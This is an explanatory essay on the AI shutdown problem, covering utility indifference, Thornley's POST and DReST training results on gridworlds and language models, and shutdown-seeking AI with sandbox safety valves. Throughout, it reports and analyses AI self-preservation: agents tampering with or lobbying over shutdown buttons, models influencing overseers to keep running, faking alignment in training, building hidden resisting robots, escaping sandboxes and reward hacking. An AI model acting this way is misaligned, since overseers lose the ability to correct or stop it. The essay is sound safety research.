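# Elliott Thornley on shutdown-seeking AI and other answers to the shutdown problem

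## The shutdown problem and the most direct answers to it

The shutdown problem is the problem of designing artificial agents that do useful work and still let people turn them off. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Stuart Armstrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky posed it in *Corrigibility* (2015). The philosopher Elliott Thornley, in *The Shutdown Problem*, breaks it into three demands. The agent must:

1. shut down when someone presses a shutdown button;
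2. not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button;
3. otherwise pursue goals competently.

Demand 2 forbids causing shutdown as well as preventing it. An agent that causes its own shutdown may be no threat, but it gets little work done, and it could behave badly on purpose to make people press the button. Soares and his coauthors were interested in a broader property, which they called corrigibility. A corrigible agent also lets people modify it, repairs its own safety measures, and continues to do so as it builds new agents. Thornley considers only shutdown, and calls an agent shutdownable if it does not resist being shut down.

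Some AI systems are shutdownable for trivial reasons. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, has no information that anyone could turn it off and could do nothing about it if it had. Shutdown becomes a problem with agents that understand their situation, have tools, and pursue goals, because being shut down would interfere with almost any goal. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." By 2022, language models had sometimes expressed a desire to avoid shutdown so that they could pursue their goals. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, cites work by Schlatter and colleagues from the same year for the claim that connected and aware agents will be able to resist shutdown.

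Thornley proposes an agent that is neutral about when it is shut down, while the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose one that seeks shutdown. Both proposals respond to difficulties that preferences create for more direct answers.

### Why complete preferences cause trouble

Thornley defines "preference" in terms of behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it would choose that option every time, and lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose one and sometimes the other. The options can be trajectories, which are possible lives of the agent from start to shutdown, or lotteries, which are probability distributions over trajectories. The length of a trajectory is the number of timesteps before shutdown.

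An agent that lacks a preference between two options either is indifferent or has a preferential gap. Indifference ends when one option improves or worsens. Someone indifferent between two envelopes, each holding three dollar bills, will reliably take whichever one gains a fourth. A preferential gap survives at least some improvement or worsening of one option. In Thornley's example, a customer sometimes picks pistachio ice cream and sometimes mint, and still does so after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, yet always picks mint with chips over plain mint. No scale of utilities can represent these preferences, since pistachio would have to score the same as both plain mint and the preferred mint with chips. Preferences are incomplete if they contain at least one such gap and complete otherwise.

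Completeness is a stronger requirement than it sounds. Take an agent whose job is to earn money. To be useful, it must prefer a long life in which it earns $2 to an equally long life in which it earns $1. If its preferences are complete, it can lack a preference between a short life, in which someone presses the button early, and at most one of these long lives.

The agent has no preferential gaps, so whenever it lacks a preference between two options, it is indifferent between them. Improving or worsening either option then gives it a preference. If the agent lacks a preference between the short life and the $1 long life, it prefers the $2 long life to the short life, because the $2 long life is better than the $1 long life. If it instead lacks a preference between the short life and the $2 long life, it prefers the short life to the $1 long life, because the $1 long life is worse than the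 $2 long life. So the agent can lack a preference between the short life and at most one of the two long lives.

A useful agent will have many preferences besides this one. It will rank long lives earning $1, $2, $3, $4 and so on, and it can be indifferent between any given short life and at most one of these long lives. If that long life is the one earning $2, the agent prefers the short life to a long life earning $1, and prefers long lives earning $3 or more to the short life. So in almost every such comparison, it has a preference about when shutdown comes.

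An agent that prefers a longer life won't necessarily tamper with the shutdown button, so Thornley proves a separate theorem to connect the two. He imagines an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Under conditions that look innocuous (for instance, that the agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on what else is on offer), an agent that prefers the button unpressed will try to prevent the press, and one that prefers it pressed will try to cause it. Suppose the agent ranks lotteries by expected dollars, a short life earns $2, and a long life earns $3. If leaving the button alone means a one-half chance of a press, the agent expects $2.50. If interfering cuts that chance to one tenth, it expects $2.90, so it would pay up to 40 cents to interfere. If the long life earned only $1, the agent would pay to raise the chance of a press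 instead. A further theorem shows that the more an agent cares about later timesteps, the more it will give up early on to influence the button later, and this patience is also part of what makes an agent useful.

Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, found the same narrow balance in a simulation of an agent that runs a car factory. Each petrol car earns the agent 2 points until the public presses a button to end petrol production, and loses it 2 points afterwards. Each electric car earns 1 point throughout. The agent can divert some of its output into lobbying to change when the button is pressed, and with these rewards it lobbies for a later press. Holtman then varied the reward for electric cars after the press, in steps of half a point. The agent lobbied for a later press when this reward was below 2 points, for an earlier press when it was above 2, and not at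 all when it was exactly 2.

### Training the agent to behave

The most obvious answer is to train agents always to do what people want, which Thornley calls Full Alignment. Such an agent would shut down whenever people wanted it to, and the appeal of Full Alignment is that it would also solve many other problems. A less ambitious answer, Reliable Aversion, is to train the agent to have some goal, such as making money, and an aversion to resisting shutdown that always takes priority. The agent might still have incentives of the kind the theorem describes, but they would never determine what it does.

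Thornley gives four reasons to fear that either kind of training could miss its target:

- Trainers may reward the wrong behaviour, because they cannot always tell what an agent has done. An agent that tampers with its button in some way they fail to notice may earn full reward for it.
- Even correct rewards can teach the wrong lesson. An agent punished for several kinds of resistance may learn to avoid those kinds and nothing more general, and then come upon a new one after release.
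- The agent may start working against its trainers partway through. If it has already picked up some other goal and understands that it is in training, pretending to be aligned or averse may be the best way to protect that goal.
- Nobody can yet inspect a trained agent and confirm which lesson it learned.

Several of these worries stem from the complexity of human preferences. Full Alignment clearly depends on the details of those preferences, and Thornley argues that Reliable Aversion does too. An agent that delays shutdown by manipulating its user is resisting, while one that delays it by doing its job so well that the user keeps it running is not. To distinguish resistance from acceptable behaviour in every case, the agent needs a good understanding of what people would and would not accept. Thornley's main motive for his own proposal is that he expects simpler conditions to be easier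 to instil.

Thornley thinks Full Alignment and Reliable Aversion are both good targets, and expects them to serve as the first and second lines of defence. He thinks even a weak and patchy aversion would be useful, since it would still give the agent some reason not to resist. The four worries do not show that either approach will fail, and Thornley does not claim that they do. His case for a third line needs only a real chance that the other two fail, and the worries are enough to establish that chance.

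### Utility indifference

A designer could also try to remove the agent's incentive to tamper, rather than train the agent to overrule it. Soares and his coauthors imagined an agent with two utility functions, one for its normal work and one for shutting down, and a button that switches between them. Goldstein and Robinson (2024) point out in *Shutdown-seeking AI* that the agent will try to talk people into pressing the button if the shutdown function carries a lot of weight, and has an incentive to keep them from pressing it if that function carries little. Utility indifference adjusts the weights so that, before any press, the agent expects to do equally well whether or not the button is pressed.

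The adjustment compensates the agent for being shut down. Suppose an agent expects 100 units of utility from continuing its work and 5 from shutting down. When someone presses the button, the agent receives a one-off correction of 95, so it expects the same utility either way. If the expected utility of continuing rises to 150, the correction rises to 145, so nobody has to find the balancing number by hand in advance, as Holtman did with his electric cars.

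Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, put this in general form. When an agent switches from one reward function to another, it receives a corrective reward:

*correction = (best expected future reward under the old function) − (expected future reward under the new one)*

They illustrate it with a robot at a concert. At the door, the robot gives wristbands to people who look old enough to drink, with a small penalty if a human check catches a mistake. Later it serves drinks and gets a reward for serving people with wristbands. A robot that maximises the two rewards together gives everyone a wristband, because its expected reward is then 99/100, compared with 149/300 if it sorts people by how old they look. The corrective reward removes the gain from giving out extra wristbands, so the robot sorts people by how old they look and then serves drinks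 to whoever has a wristband.

A related method, called effective disbelief, gives the agent the same fixed reward whenever some event occurs. If the agent cannot affect the chance of that event, it then acts exactly as though the event were impossible. Similarly, a gambler whose payoff is fixed whenever a coin lands heads will bet on tails at any odds, just like someone convinced that heads can never come up.

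These methods are attractive because they are simple operations on a reward that people may not fully understand, and because they should still work for agents much more capable than their makers. Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that the corrective reward is not stable, because an agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting it. They suggest reducing the subtracted term by a small fraction, so that the agent has a slight reason to keep the correction. They present indifference as a step towards corrigibility, in which an agent would actively help the people guiding it.

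The details of the compensation matter. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version, in which the compensation for shutting down equals what the agent would expect to receive once it had reached the point where the button works. That agent allows shutdown if avoiding the button would leave it worse off. But it may still have an incentive to avoid reaching that point at all, or to turn itself into an agent without a button.

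### Holtman's variant and the objections

Holtman set out to repair the design with a correction of the same form as Armstrong and O'Rourke's. When the button is pressed, his factory agent receives what it could have earned under its normal reward function, minus what it can now earn under the shutdown one. With this correction, the agent stopped lobbying at every level of lobbying power he reported. He also ran two versions modelled on the 2015 design. One lobbied to delay the press, and the other lobbied to bring it forward once its lobbying power was high enough.

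Thornley has three objections to Armstrong's and Holtman's proposals. The first two arise because the proposed agents behave as if they were certain that shutdown will never happen. They therefore have no incentive to preserve their ability to respond to a shutdown command, and they will make long-term investments even when shutdown is very likely to arrive before the returns do. The third objection is that each proposal specifies a utility function but no method for getting an agent to have it.

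Holtman has a partial answer to the problem of preserving the ability to shut an agent down. The 2015 analysis placed the agent's reward function outside the world, where nothing could damage it, so the agent did nothing to protect it. Holtman traces some of the trouble in that analysis to this modelling choice, and puts the reward function inside the world instead. His agent then has a reason to guard it, including the part that governs shutdown, as long as there is any chance that the shutdown button will be pressed. But other gains can outweigh that reason. In one simulation, the agent gave up its correction term in return for six extra petrol cars. When Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 points for any change to the reward function, it took about 5,000 cars.

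He also found that the basic version neglects the equipment it will need after a press. In one run, an outside process was going to disable electric-car production at timestep 10, and the agent could stop it early on by giving up one car. The basic agent did not do so. Holtman then added a second term that heavily penalized the agent whenever it could no longer do minimally well at its post-press task, and with this change the agent gave up the car.

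Thornley's first objection is therefore too sweeping when applied to the finished design, which preserves much of what shutdown requires. But it still partly applies to the button itself. Holtman's agent gains nothing from pressing or disabling the button, and he relies on designers to ensure that doing either takes substantial resources. For the same reason, the agent would gain nothing from repairing a button that had broken on its own. The design also has a weakness involving new agents. The penalty term discourages the factory agent from building a second, unstoppable line of petrol cars, but not an unstoppable line that makes only petrol engines, because the shutdown reward counts finished cars. For his proof, Holtman assumes that advanced agents will generally want to keep control of whatever they build.

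Holtman concedes the point about investment. His agent can predict exactly when the button will be pressed, but the prediction doesn't affect what it invests in. In one run, it halted production at timestep 6 to install an improvement for building petrol cars faster, but the button was pressed at the end of that step and the agent never used the improvement. Holtman regards this as a tradeoff for safety, as with most safety mechanisms. He cautions that "the agent believes the button will never be pressed" is only an approximate description, since the prediction affects the agent's choices in some corner cases.

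The question of training is harder to answer from these papers. Holtman presents his correction as a layer that designers can add to any agent that maximises utility, however advanced, and argues that it would also improve the safety of learning agents, under some constraints. But his simulated agent doesn't learn. It knows its world perfectly from the first timestep, and designers can edit its reward function directly. Armstrong and O'Rourke likewise assume an agent that already knows the true model of its world and maximises the reward they write down. When people train an agent, they choose the rewards, but the agent may end up with a different goal, which is Thornley's second worry about Full Alignment.

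Goldstein and Robinson reach a similar verdict for a different reason. They grant that utility indifference has one advantage over their own proposal, which is that it gives the agent no motive to manipulate people into pressing the button. But they think it would be considerably harder to train. Trainers could, in their view, use reinforcement learning, the method of shaping behaviour through rewards, to reward an agent whenever it shuts down. Getting an agent to hold its normal goals and the goal of shutdown in exactly the right proportion would be more difficult. In Holtman's hand-tuned factory, an error of half a point in either direction was enough to make the agent start lobbying again.

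## Thornley's proposal for an AI neutral about when it is shut down

The argument that a useful agent will nearly always care when shutdown comes depends on the assumption that its preferences are complete. Thornley proposes to drop that assumption. His POST-Agents Proposal, which he first called the Incomplete Preferences Proposal, is to train agents to satisfy a condition named Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST:

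1. The agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
2. The agent lacks a preference between every pair of trajectories of different lengths.

The money-earning agent can then prefer the $2 long life to the $1 long life, yet lack a preference between the short life and either of them, which would be impossible if its preferences were complete. Raising the long life to $3, or to $3 million, would not make the agent prefer it to the short life. A POST-agent lacks a preference between lives of different lengths however much either is improved or worsened, whereas the ice cream customer would prefer pistachio if the mint had raisins in it.

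POST leaves open what the agent prefers among trajectories of the same length. It might want more money in its user's account, or only paperclips, the field's stock example of a misaligned goal. Thornley argues that the agent would allow shutdown in either case, so trainers who failed to give it good goals could still turn it off. POST should also be easy to reward accurately, because trainers can observe how long a trajectory lasted.

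### From POST to Neutrality

An agent that lacks a preference chooses at random, but Thornley argues that a POST-agent can have a preference between resisting shutdown and allowing it. Agents in the wider world choose between lotteries. Resisting might leave a 1% chance of shutdown at the first timestep and allowing it a 99% chance, but under both options shutdown could come at the first timestep or the second. Thornley calls two lotteries same-length if they give positive probability to exactly the same trajectory lengths, and a POST-agent can have preferences between same-length lotteries.

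He argues that competent agents will only face choices of this kind. An agent that gave some length a probability of zero could never raise that probability by updating on evidence. It might even accept a bet in which it would lose everything if that length came about and gain nothing otherwise.

The next premise is that an agent will not give anything up to shift probability between options if it has no preference between them. Suppose an ice cream shop gives away cones, spins a wheel to decide the flavour, and offers to bias the wheel for a dollar. A customer with no preference among the flavours will refuse. It would be odd for a customer to spin the wheel on Monday, when they could pick a flavour instead, and then pay for a better chance of one flavour on Tuesday, when they have to spin.

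Thornley expects ordinary training to teach the same lesson. For example, if a coffee-fetching robot bribed the barista to improve its chance of getting the right-hand one of two identical cups, it would be wasting its user's money, and trainers would penalise it.

The flavours in the ice cream case are all about equally good, while a POST-agent must refuse to give anything up to get one life rather than another, even when the first contains a million times more of what it wants. This refusal is less intuitive. But the comparison of Monday with Tuesday still applies, because by definition the agent would choose at random between the two lives if offered them directly.

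Neutrality follows if POST holds for lotteries as well as trajectories. Thornley secures this extension either by training or by three further conditions on the agent's preferences. Each lottery can be divided by length into what the agent gets if shutdown comes early and what it gets if shutdown comes late. The agent has no preference between the two parts, so it won't accept a worse version of either to make early or late shutdown more likely. The exact condition is that, for any two same-length lotteries X and Y, the agent always chooses X if it likes X at least as much as Y given every length and prefers X given at least one. Thornley called an earlier version of this condition Timestep Dominance.

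### Allow or Resist

Suppose an agent whose only goal is to make paperclips learns that people intend to shut it down. If it resisted, it would give up the one paperclip it could otherwise make at timestep 1, but it would be much more likely to be running at timestep 2, when it can make two.

| | Shutdown at timestep 2 | Shutdown at timestep 3 | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (probability 0.9) | 3 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
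| Resist | 0 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 2 paperclips (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options within each column. If shutdown comes at timestep 2, it gets 1 paperclip by allowing shutdown and 0 by resisting. If shutdown comes at timestep 3, it gets 3 by allowing shutdown and 2 by resisting. It therefore allows shutdown.

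Reasoning of this form can go badly wrong. Thornley discusses the philosopher James Joyce's case of a shady character who asks for $10 to protect your car. Whether you come back to a smashed windscreen or an intact one, you would rather have kept the $10. You should still pay, because paying makes a smashed windscreen much less likely. Thornley replies that you prefer paying and having an intact windscreen to not paying and having a smashed one, while the POST-agent has no matching preference, since it does not prefer two paperclips in a long life to one in a short life.

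The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, compares such agents to a tax-dodger who reasons that, whether or not he is jailed, he will be better off if he hasn't paid. He objects that a longer life is often worth preferring because the agent can use it to do more good. Thornley's reply shows that the agent is consistent by its own standards, but does not help users who would have wanted the agent to keep running.

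The result also depends on a condition that Thornley calls Resisting Shutdown is Costly. For every way of resisting shutdown, there must be a way of allowing it that the agent prefers given at least one length and likes at least as much given every other length. He thinks this is almost always true, since resisting takes time, energy and computing power that the agent could use to pursue its goals. People can make resisting less attractive, for example by refusing to trade with agents that resist.

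The condition fails if an agent treats its own survival as evidence. Suppose that surviving after resisting would convince the agent that it was powerful and lead it to expect to make 10 paperclips at timestep 2. Resisting is still worse if shutdown comes early (0 paperclips rather than 1), but it is now better if shutdown comes late (10 rather than 3), so neutrality no longer determines what the agent chooses.

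Thornley's most interesting reply is that surviving after barely resisting shutdown would be even stronger evidence of an agent's power. In his example, token resistance yields 11 paperclips given late shutdown, so a neutral agent prefers it to determined resistance. But token resistance raises the chance of late shutdown only from 0.1 to 0.1001. He also expects agents to be less sure of human intentions than of their own power, in which case surviving after allowing shutdown would be the better news. These predictions about what future agents will believe give weaker assurance than the proof does in the ordinary case.

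An agent could also block shutdown by accident, for example by building its paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button. Thornley proposes having several independent ways to shut it down. If the agent builds other agents to help it, he expects it to copy itself, because that is easiest, and the copies would be neutral too.

### Making a neutral agent useful

Neutrality leaves many everyday choices open. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 now, or $3 later if it is still running. The first option is better if shutdown comes early, and the second is better if it comes late. To settle such cases, Thornley derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+. Under this condition, the agent takes a weighted sum of an option's expected utilities given each possible shutdown time, ignoring how likely the option makes each time. With equal weights, the first option scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the second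 scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent chooses the second.

The weights need not be equal. Trainers can set them so that the agent acts as though some lengths were more likely than others, as long as it also acts as though nothing it does could change those probabilities. Thornley compares the agent to a person who is certain that they cannot affect their chance of dying at any moment. That person would still save for the future and would see no point in fighting death, though they might be reckless.

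### Training an agent to choose at random

Reinforcement learning usually pushes agents towards fixed choices. In the standard setting, where an agent can always tell what state it is in, at least one of the best policies involves no randomness. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) get round this by changing the reward and limiting what the agent can remember. The agent runs through the same environment many times, and its reward shrinks as it repeats a trajectory length. It cannot observe or remember its earlier runs, so it can't alternate between lengths and does best by choosing at random.

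They call this method Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. Each run is a mini-episode, and a series of runs is a meta-episode. In mini-episode *i*, the reward for collecting a coin of value *c* is:

*reward = λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × (c/m)*

Here *λ* is a constant between 0 and 1, *N* is the number of times the agent has already chosen its current trajectory length in the series, and *k* is the number of lengths available. The term *(i − 1)/k* is the number of times it would have chosen that length if it had split its earlier runs evenly. Dividing by *m*, the most coin value the agent could collect in a trajectory of that length, stops longer trajectories from earning more reward simply because they contain more coins.

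Suppose *λ* = 0.9, there are two possible lengths, and an agent chose the long one in each of its first four runs. In the fifth run, choosing the long one again earns 0.9² = 0.81 times the usual reward, while choosing the short one earns 0.9⁻² ≈ 1.23 times the usual reward. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy that maximises expected reward over a series of two or more runs chooses each length equally often and collects as much as possible within each.

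### Tests on gridworlds and language models

The first agents trained this way moved around small grids collecting coins. In the main example, an agent had four timesteps, and pressing a button on one square gave it four more. The most valuable coin it could collect was worth 2 if it left the button alone and 3 if it pressed it. Thornley and colleagues trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward equal to the value of each coin. Each agent trained for 131,072 runs, in 2,048 series of 64.

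They scored the agents on two measures, where *L* is the trajectory length and *C* the coin value collected:

- *usefulness = Σ Pr(L = l) × E(C | L = l) / max E(C | L = l)*, the expected share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose;
- *neutrality = −Σ Pr(L = l) × log₂ Pr(L = l)*, which with two lengths runs from 0 for an agent that always picks the same one to 1 for an agent that picks each half the time.

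The ordinary agents learned to press the button almost every time, and the DReST agents about half the time. Both groups came close to the maximum usefulness score in about the same number of runs.

For complex tasks in the real world, nobody will know the exact value of *m*, so Thornley and colleagues trained more agents without dividing by it. They varied one coin's value from a hundredth to a hundred times the other's. The neutrality score stayed above 0.5 as long as neither coin was worth more than ten times the other. An agent that picks one length 89% of the time scores about 0.5. The researchers argue that even a lopsided random choice is enough, because it would make no sense for an agent to leave a choice to a biased coin flip and then give something up to bias the flip further.

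In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) moved from these simple agents to neural networks and tested the networks on grids not seen in training. With two standard training algorithms, DReST agents had neutrality scores of 0.75 and 0.77, against 0 for ordinary agents. The DReST agents also had higher usefulness scores, 0.74 with both algorithms against 0.67 and 0.64, which surprised the researchers. The ordinary agents had done better on the training grids, and Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from overfitting to those grids.

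This usefulness score compares an agent only with others that run for the same length of time. Thorstad describes a grid where the agent has two timesteps and can press a button to get three more, which let it collect a second coin. An agent that presses the button half the time gets a perfect score but collects fewer coins on average than one that always presses it, and the shortfall grows without limit as the later coins become more valuable. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from what people ordinarily mean by usefulness.

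The tests on language models come closest to showing whether an AI would resist shutdown. In the first, DReST training made a small model from Meta less likely to influence a human overseer in order to run for longer. The model chose to do so on 47% of prompts, down from 91%. A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* covers two larger models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both were trained on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts, each offering two short trajectories and two long ones, with one of each pair better than the other. On new kinds of task, both models then split their choices almost evenly between the better short option and the better long one.

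Another 500 prompts had the same structure as Allow or Resist. In these prompts, influencing shutdown raised the model's expected score but lowered its score given each shutdown time. Neither model's DReST training had included such choices.

| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown, before and after training | Share of prompts where influencing was the likeliest choice, before and after |
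|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 → 0.30 | 59% → 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.42 → 0.23 | 53% → 0% |

This is evidence for the step from POST to Neutrality, because the training rewarded only random choice between lengths. If the models had just become more random, their probabilities would have moved towards 0.5. Llama's started below 0.5 and fell further, and Qwen's dropped from above 0.5 to well below it.

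But Neutrality requires an agent never to give something up for influence over shutdown. A system that always took its most likely option would now almost never make that trade, but one that sampled from these probabilities would still make it more than a fifth of the time. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown when doing so would have improved its score for every possible shutdown time, so it may partly have learned to avoid such options in general. Qwen followed the predicted pattern more closely.

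### Would the agent complete its preferences?

Even if training works, the agent might later fill in its preferential gaps and so stop being a POST-agent. Suppose a POST-agent expects a long life earning $2, and someone offers to swap this for a short life. It has no preference between the two, so it may accept. Someone then offers to swap the short life for a long life earning $1, and it may accept again, which leaves it with something worse than it started with. Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky have made versions of the argument that an agent would fill in its gaps to avoid such trades. John Wentworth and David Lorell have also argued that agents with incomplete preferences have reason to complete them.

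Thornley replies that the agent can make a plan and stick to it. It could resolve never to accept the $1 long life after giving up the $2 one, which would avoid the loss and keep the gaps in its preferences. Some philosophers consider this irrational because they think an agent's preference between two options should not depend on what happened earlier. Thornley thinks that hardly matters to an engineer, who needs only an agent that can stick to plans. So the threat of exploitation does not force an agent to complete its preferences, though trainers would still have to teach it to plan this way.

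These swaps offer a choice between lives of definite but different lengths. If Thornley is right that agents in the wider world choose only between same-length lotteries, they will not be offered such swaps there, and Neutrality+ gives them complete preferences over the options they do face. He concedes, however, that neutral agents violate Independence, another standard principle of decision theory, which requires that an agent's preference between two lotteries stay the same when each is mixed, at the same odds, with a third. Agents that violate Independence are vulnerable to other traps, which might again give them reason to change their preferences.

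### Managing the news

The same feature of neutral agents gives them a reason to manage the news, which means arranging in advance to resist shutdown after good news or to seek it after bad news. Soares and his coauthors described the problem in 2015, and Thornley adapts one of their cases. An agent earns its user $1 at each of the first two timesteps, and what happens after that depends on a coin toss. If the toss goes badly, the agent will earn nothing at timestep 3 and shut down at timestep 4. If the toss goes well, people will probably shut the agent down at timestep 3, but if they don't, it will earn another $3 before shutting down at timestep 4.

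Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if the toss goes well. The probabilities are then as follows:

| Outcome | Total earned | Don't Interfere | Build Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad toss, late shutdown | $2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Good toss, early shutdown | $2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Good toss, late shutdown | $5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If the agent is shut down early, it earns $2 either way. If it is shut down late, its expected utility is (0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 5)/0.6 = 2.5 for not interfering and (0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 5)/0.9 ≈ 3.33 for building the robot. A neutral agent therefore builds the robot, because doing so makes the $5 outcome a larger share of the cases in which shutdown comes late, even though the agent gains nothing from a longer life as such.

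If the robot costs $1, the choice reverses. Building it now gives 1 rather than 2 if shutdown comes early, and about 2.33 rather than 2.5 if it comes late. But if the two shutdown times have equal weight, an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ would still build any robot that cost less than about 42 cents.

Thornley has other reasons to expect little trouble. The agent has to bind itself before the news arrives, because once the coin has landed, a neutral agent won't spend resources on resisting. It will also bind itself in the cheapest way available, even if people are almost certain to notice and shut it down. In his example, it chooses an obvious robot costing 50 cents over a hidden one costing $1, despite a 99% chance that the obvious one will lead to immediate shutdown.

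In the remaining cases, the method that uses the fewest resources is also a hidden one. Thornley expects the agent in these cases to arrange its own immediate shutdown after all but the very best news. This removes most of the bad outcomes from later shutdown times, so resisting after the best news would add little and might not be worth the resources.

Thornley counts managing the news as a problem for many proposed solutions, including his own, but he claims other advantages over utility indifference. Armstrong's and Holtman's agents act as though they will never be shut down, whereas a neutral agent acts only as though it cannot affect the timing of shutdown. Trainers who expect an early shutdown can therefore set the neutral agent's weights to discourage investments whose benefits would come too late.

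## Goldstein and Robinson's proposal for an AI that seeks shutdown

Goldstein and Robinson propose giving an AI a single final goal, to be shut down, and making it work for the chance to reach that goal. Such an AI would have no reason to resist being shut down.

Goldstein and Robinson call this strategy beneficial goal misalignment. Most attempts to design a safe goal aim for one that matches what people want. Stuart Russell, for example, proposes AIs that try to achieve people's goals but start out uncertain about what those goals are. Such goals are hard to specify and reach, and an AI pursuing one may find it useful to acquire money or computing power along the way. Goldstein and Robinson instead choose a goal that people do not share but that is easy to specify and reach. An AI that could get everything it wanted by pressing a button would have no reason to seek power. It would normally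 be useless to people too, so its makers put the button out of reach and give the AI access to it in return for useful work.

The proposal violates Thornley's second demand, that an agent not cause its shutdown button to be pressed. Thorstad leaves this demand out of his statement of the problem. He does not assume that an agent would be wrong to encourage its shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

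### The button in the safe

Suppose developers worry that an AI will learn to hack. They give it the goal of pressing a shutdown button, and lock the button in a safe that opens with cryptographic codes. They also offer to open the safe once the AI has completed enough tasks. As long as the AI can't break the codes, it has to complete the tasks to reach the button. If it learns to break them, it opens the safe and shuts itself down, and never uses its new skill to harm anyone.

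Goldstein and Robinson call a barrier like the safe an unfriendly environment. It keeps the AI running until it has done useful work or gained a dangerous ability. Developers could also put the shutdown instructions on a website, to catch an AI that learns to get online, or order the AI not to shut down, to catch one that learns to disobey. Ideally, doing its tasks is the AI's easiest route to shutdown, and every other route takes a large leap in ability.

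In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) develops the idea with two nested sandboxes, or closed computing environments. The outer one is as strong as possible. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that an AI with any ability close to dangerous can quickly escape it and reach the shutdown button just outside. To catch an AI that could manipulate people, for example, developers could give it puzzles about what other people are thinking and open the inner sandbox if it solved them. The puzzles would have to be easier than manipulation itself.

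Conitzer also considers giving the AI a secondary goal, such as being helpful, to pursue if it fails to shut down. He sees two risks. The AI might spend all its time looking for a way to shut down, although he thinks developers could arrange things so that it soon does better by giving up and working on the secondary goal. And if earlier training had taught the AI to complete every objective, it might delay shutdown until it had achieved the secondary one, perhaps making major changes to the world in the process.

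### A goal that is easy to define and reward

To train an AI with rewards, developers must work out what goal they want it to have and then find a reward that captures that goal. Goldstein and Robinson argue that both steps are easier when the goal is shutdown. Human flourishing is very hard to define, but an AI could count as shut down when its use of computing power falls below some threshold. Developers already have reason to let an AI monitor its own computing power, because this helps it plan its work.

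Finding the right reward can be difficult even for simple goals. Goldstein and Robinson cite a case in which designers wanted an AI to stack Lego blocks and rewarded it according to the height of the bottom of a block, so it learned to flip the block over. To train an AI to seek shutdown, they would reward it for pressing a button in its training environment. The same goal would suit an AI that manages a business and one that writes code, so developers would not need a new safe goal for every job.

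But someone still has to decide when the AI has done enough to be given the shutdown button. When Goldstein and Robinson posted a draft on the forum LessWrong in 2023, one commenter objected that making a task the condition for shutdown brings back most of the usual alignment problems. An AI that is allowed to shut down once its work looks good to its users has a reason to make bad work look good. The shutdown goal helps mainly by giving the AI no reason to carry on after it has been given the button.

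A goal of pressing a shutdown button is also different from a goal of being off. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that an AI might come to value pressing the button for its own sake, and disconnect the button so that it could keep running after pressing it. Conitzer adds that such an AI might acquire resources to press the button many times. But an AI whose goal is just to be off might shut itself down in a disastrous way, such as by blowing up the world. He suggests combining the two goals, so that the AI aims to shut down by pressing the button.

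Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) describe a related problem in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. When developers infer a reward function from human choices, that function often rewards steps towards a goal as well as the goal itself. If the goal is shutdown, the AI may stay on to keep collecting rewards for steps towards it. They offer no experiment on shutdown, but they discuss a similar case from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent had to climb a ladder and get a key to complete the level. Completing the level ended the game, so the agent could then earn no further reward. An agent trained on a learned reward function stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely.

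In Goldstein and Robinson's design, the useful tasks are steps towards shutdown. If trainers rewarded these tasks directly to speed up learning, they might get an AI that would rather work than be off. It would be useful, but if it learned to break codes, it would have no reason to open the safe to shut itself down.

### Negative rewards

Goldstein and Robinson suggest that developers might avoid the problem with the button by building the shutdown goal more deeply into reinforcement learning. They point to work by Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, on AIXI, an idealised agent that can learn any computable environment, and on related agents. At each step, the agent acts and then receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. If no percept arrives, the agent is dead. Martin and colleagues allow the probabilities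 of the possible percepts to add up to less than 1, and interpret the shortfall as the probability of death:

*probability of death = 1 − Σ Pr(percept | history, action)*

A dead agent receives no more rewards, so death has a value of 0 even though nobody has assigned it that value. Suppose an agent that does not discount later rewards can live for three more steps, with a reward of 0.5 at each. Living is worth 1.5, so the agent avoids death. If its designers subtract 1 from every reward, living is worth −1.5 and death is still worth 0, so the agent prefers to die. In the standard setting, where the probabilities add up to 1, shifting every reward by the same amount does not change what the agent does. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if its rewards are never negative, and seeks it if they are always negative.

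An AI with negative rewards would gain nothing by pressing a disconnected button, because the negative rewards would continue. But it would be indifferent to how it shut down, which again raises Conitzer's worry about disastrous methods. Martin and colleagues warn that such an agent "will pose a safety risk in itself", and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself would be a significant design challenge.

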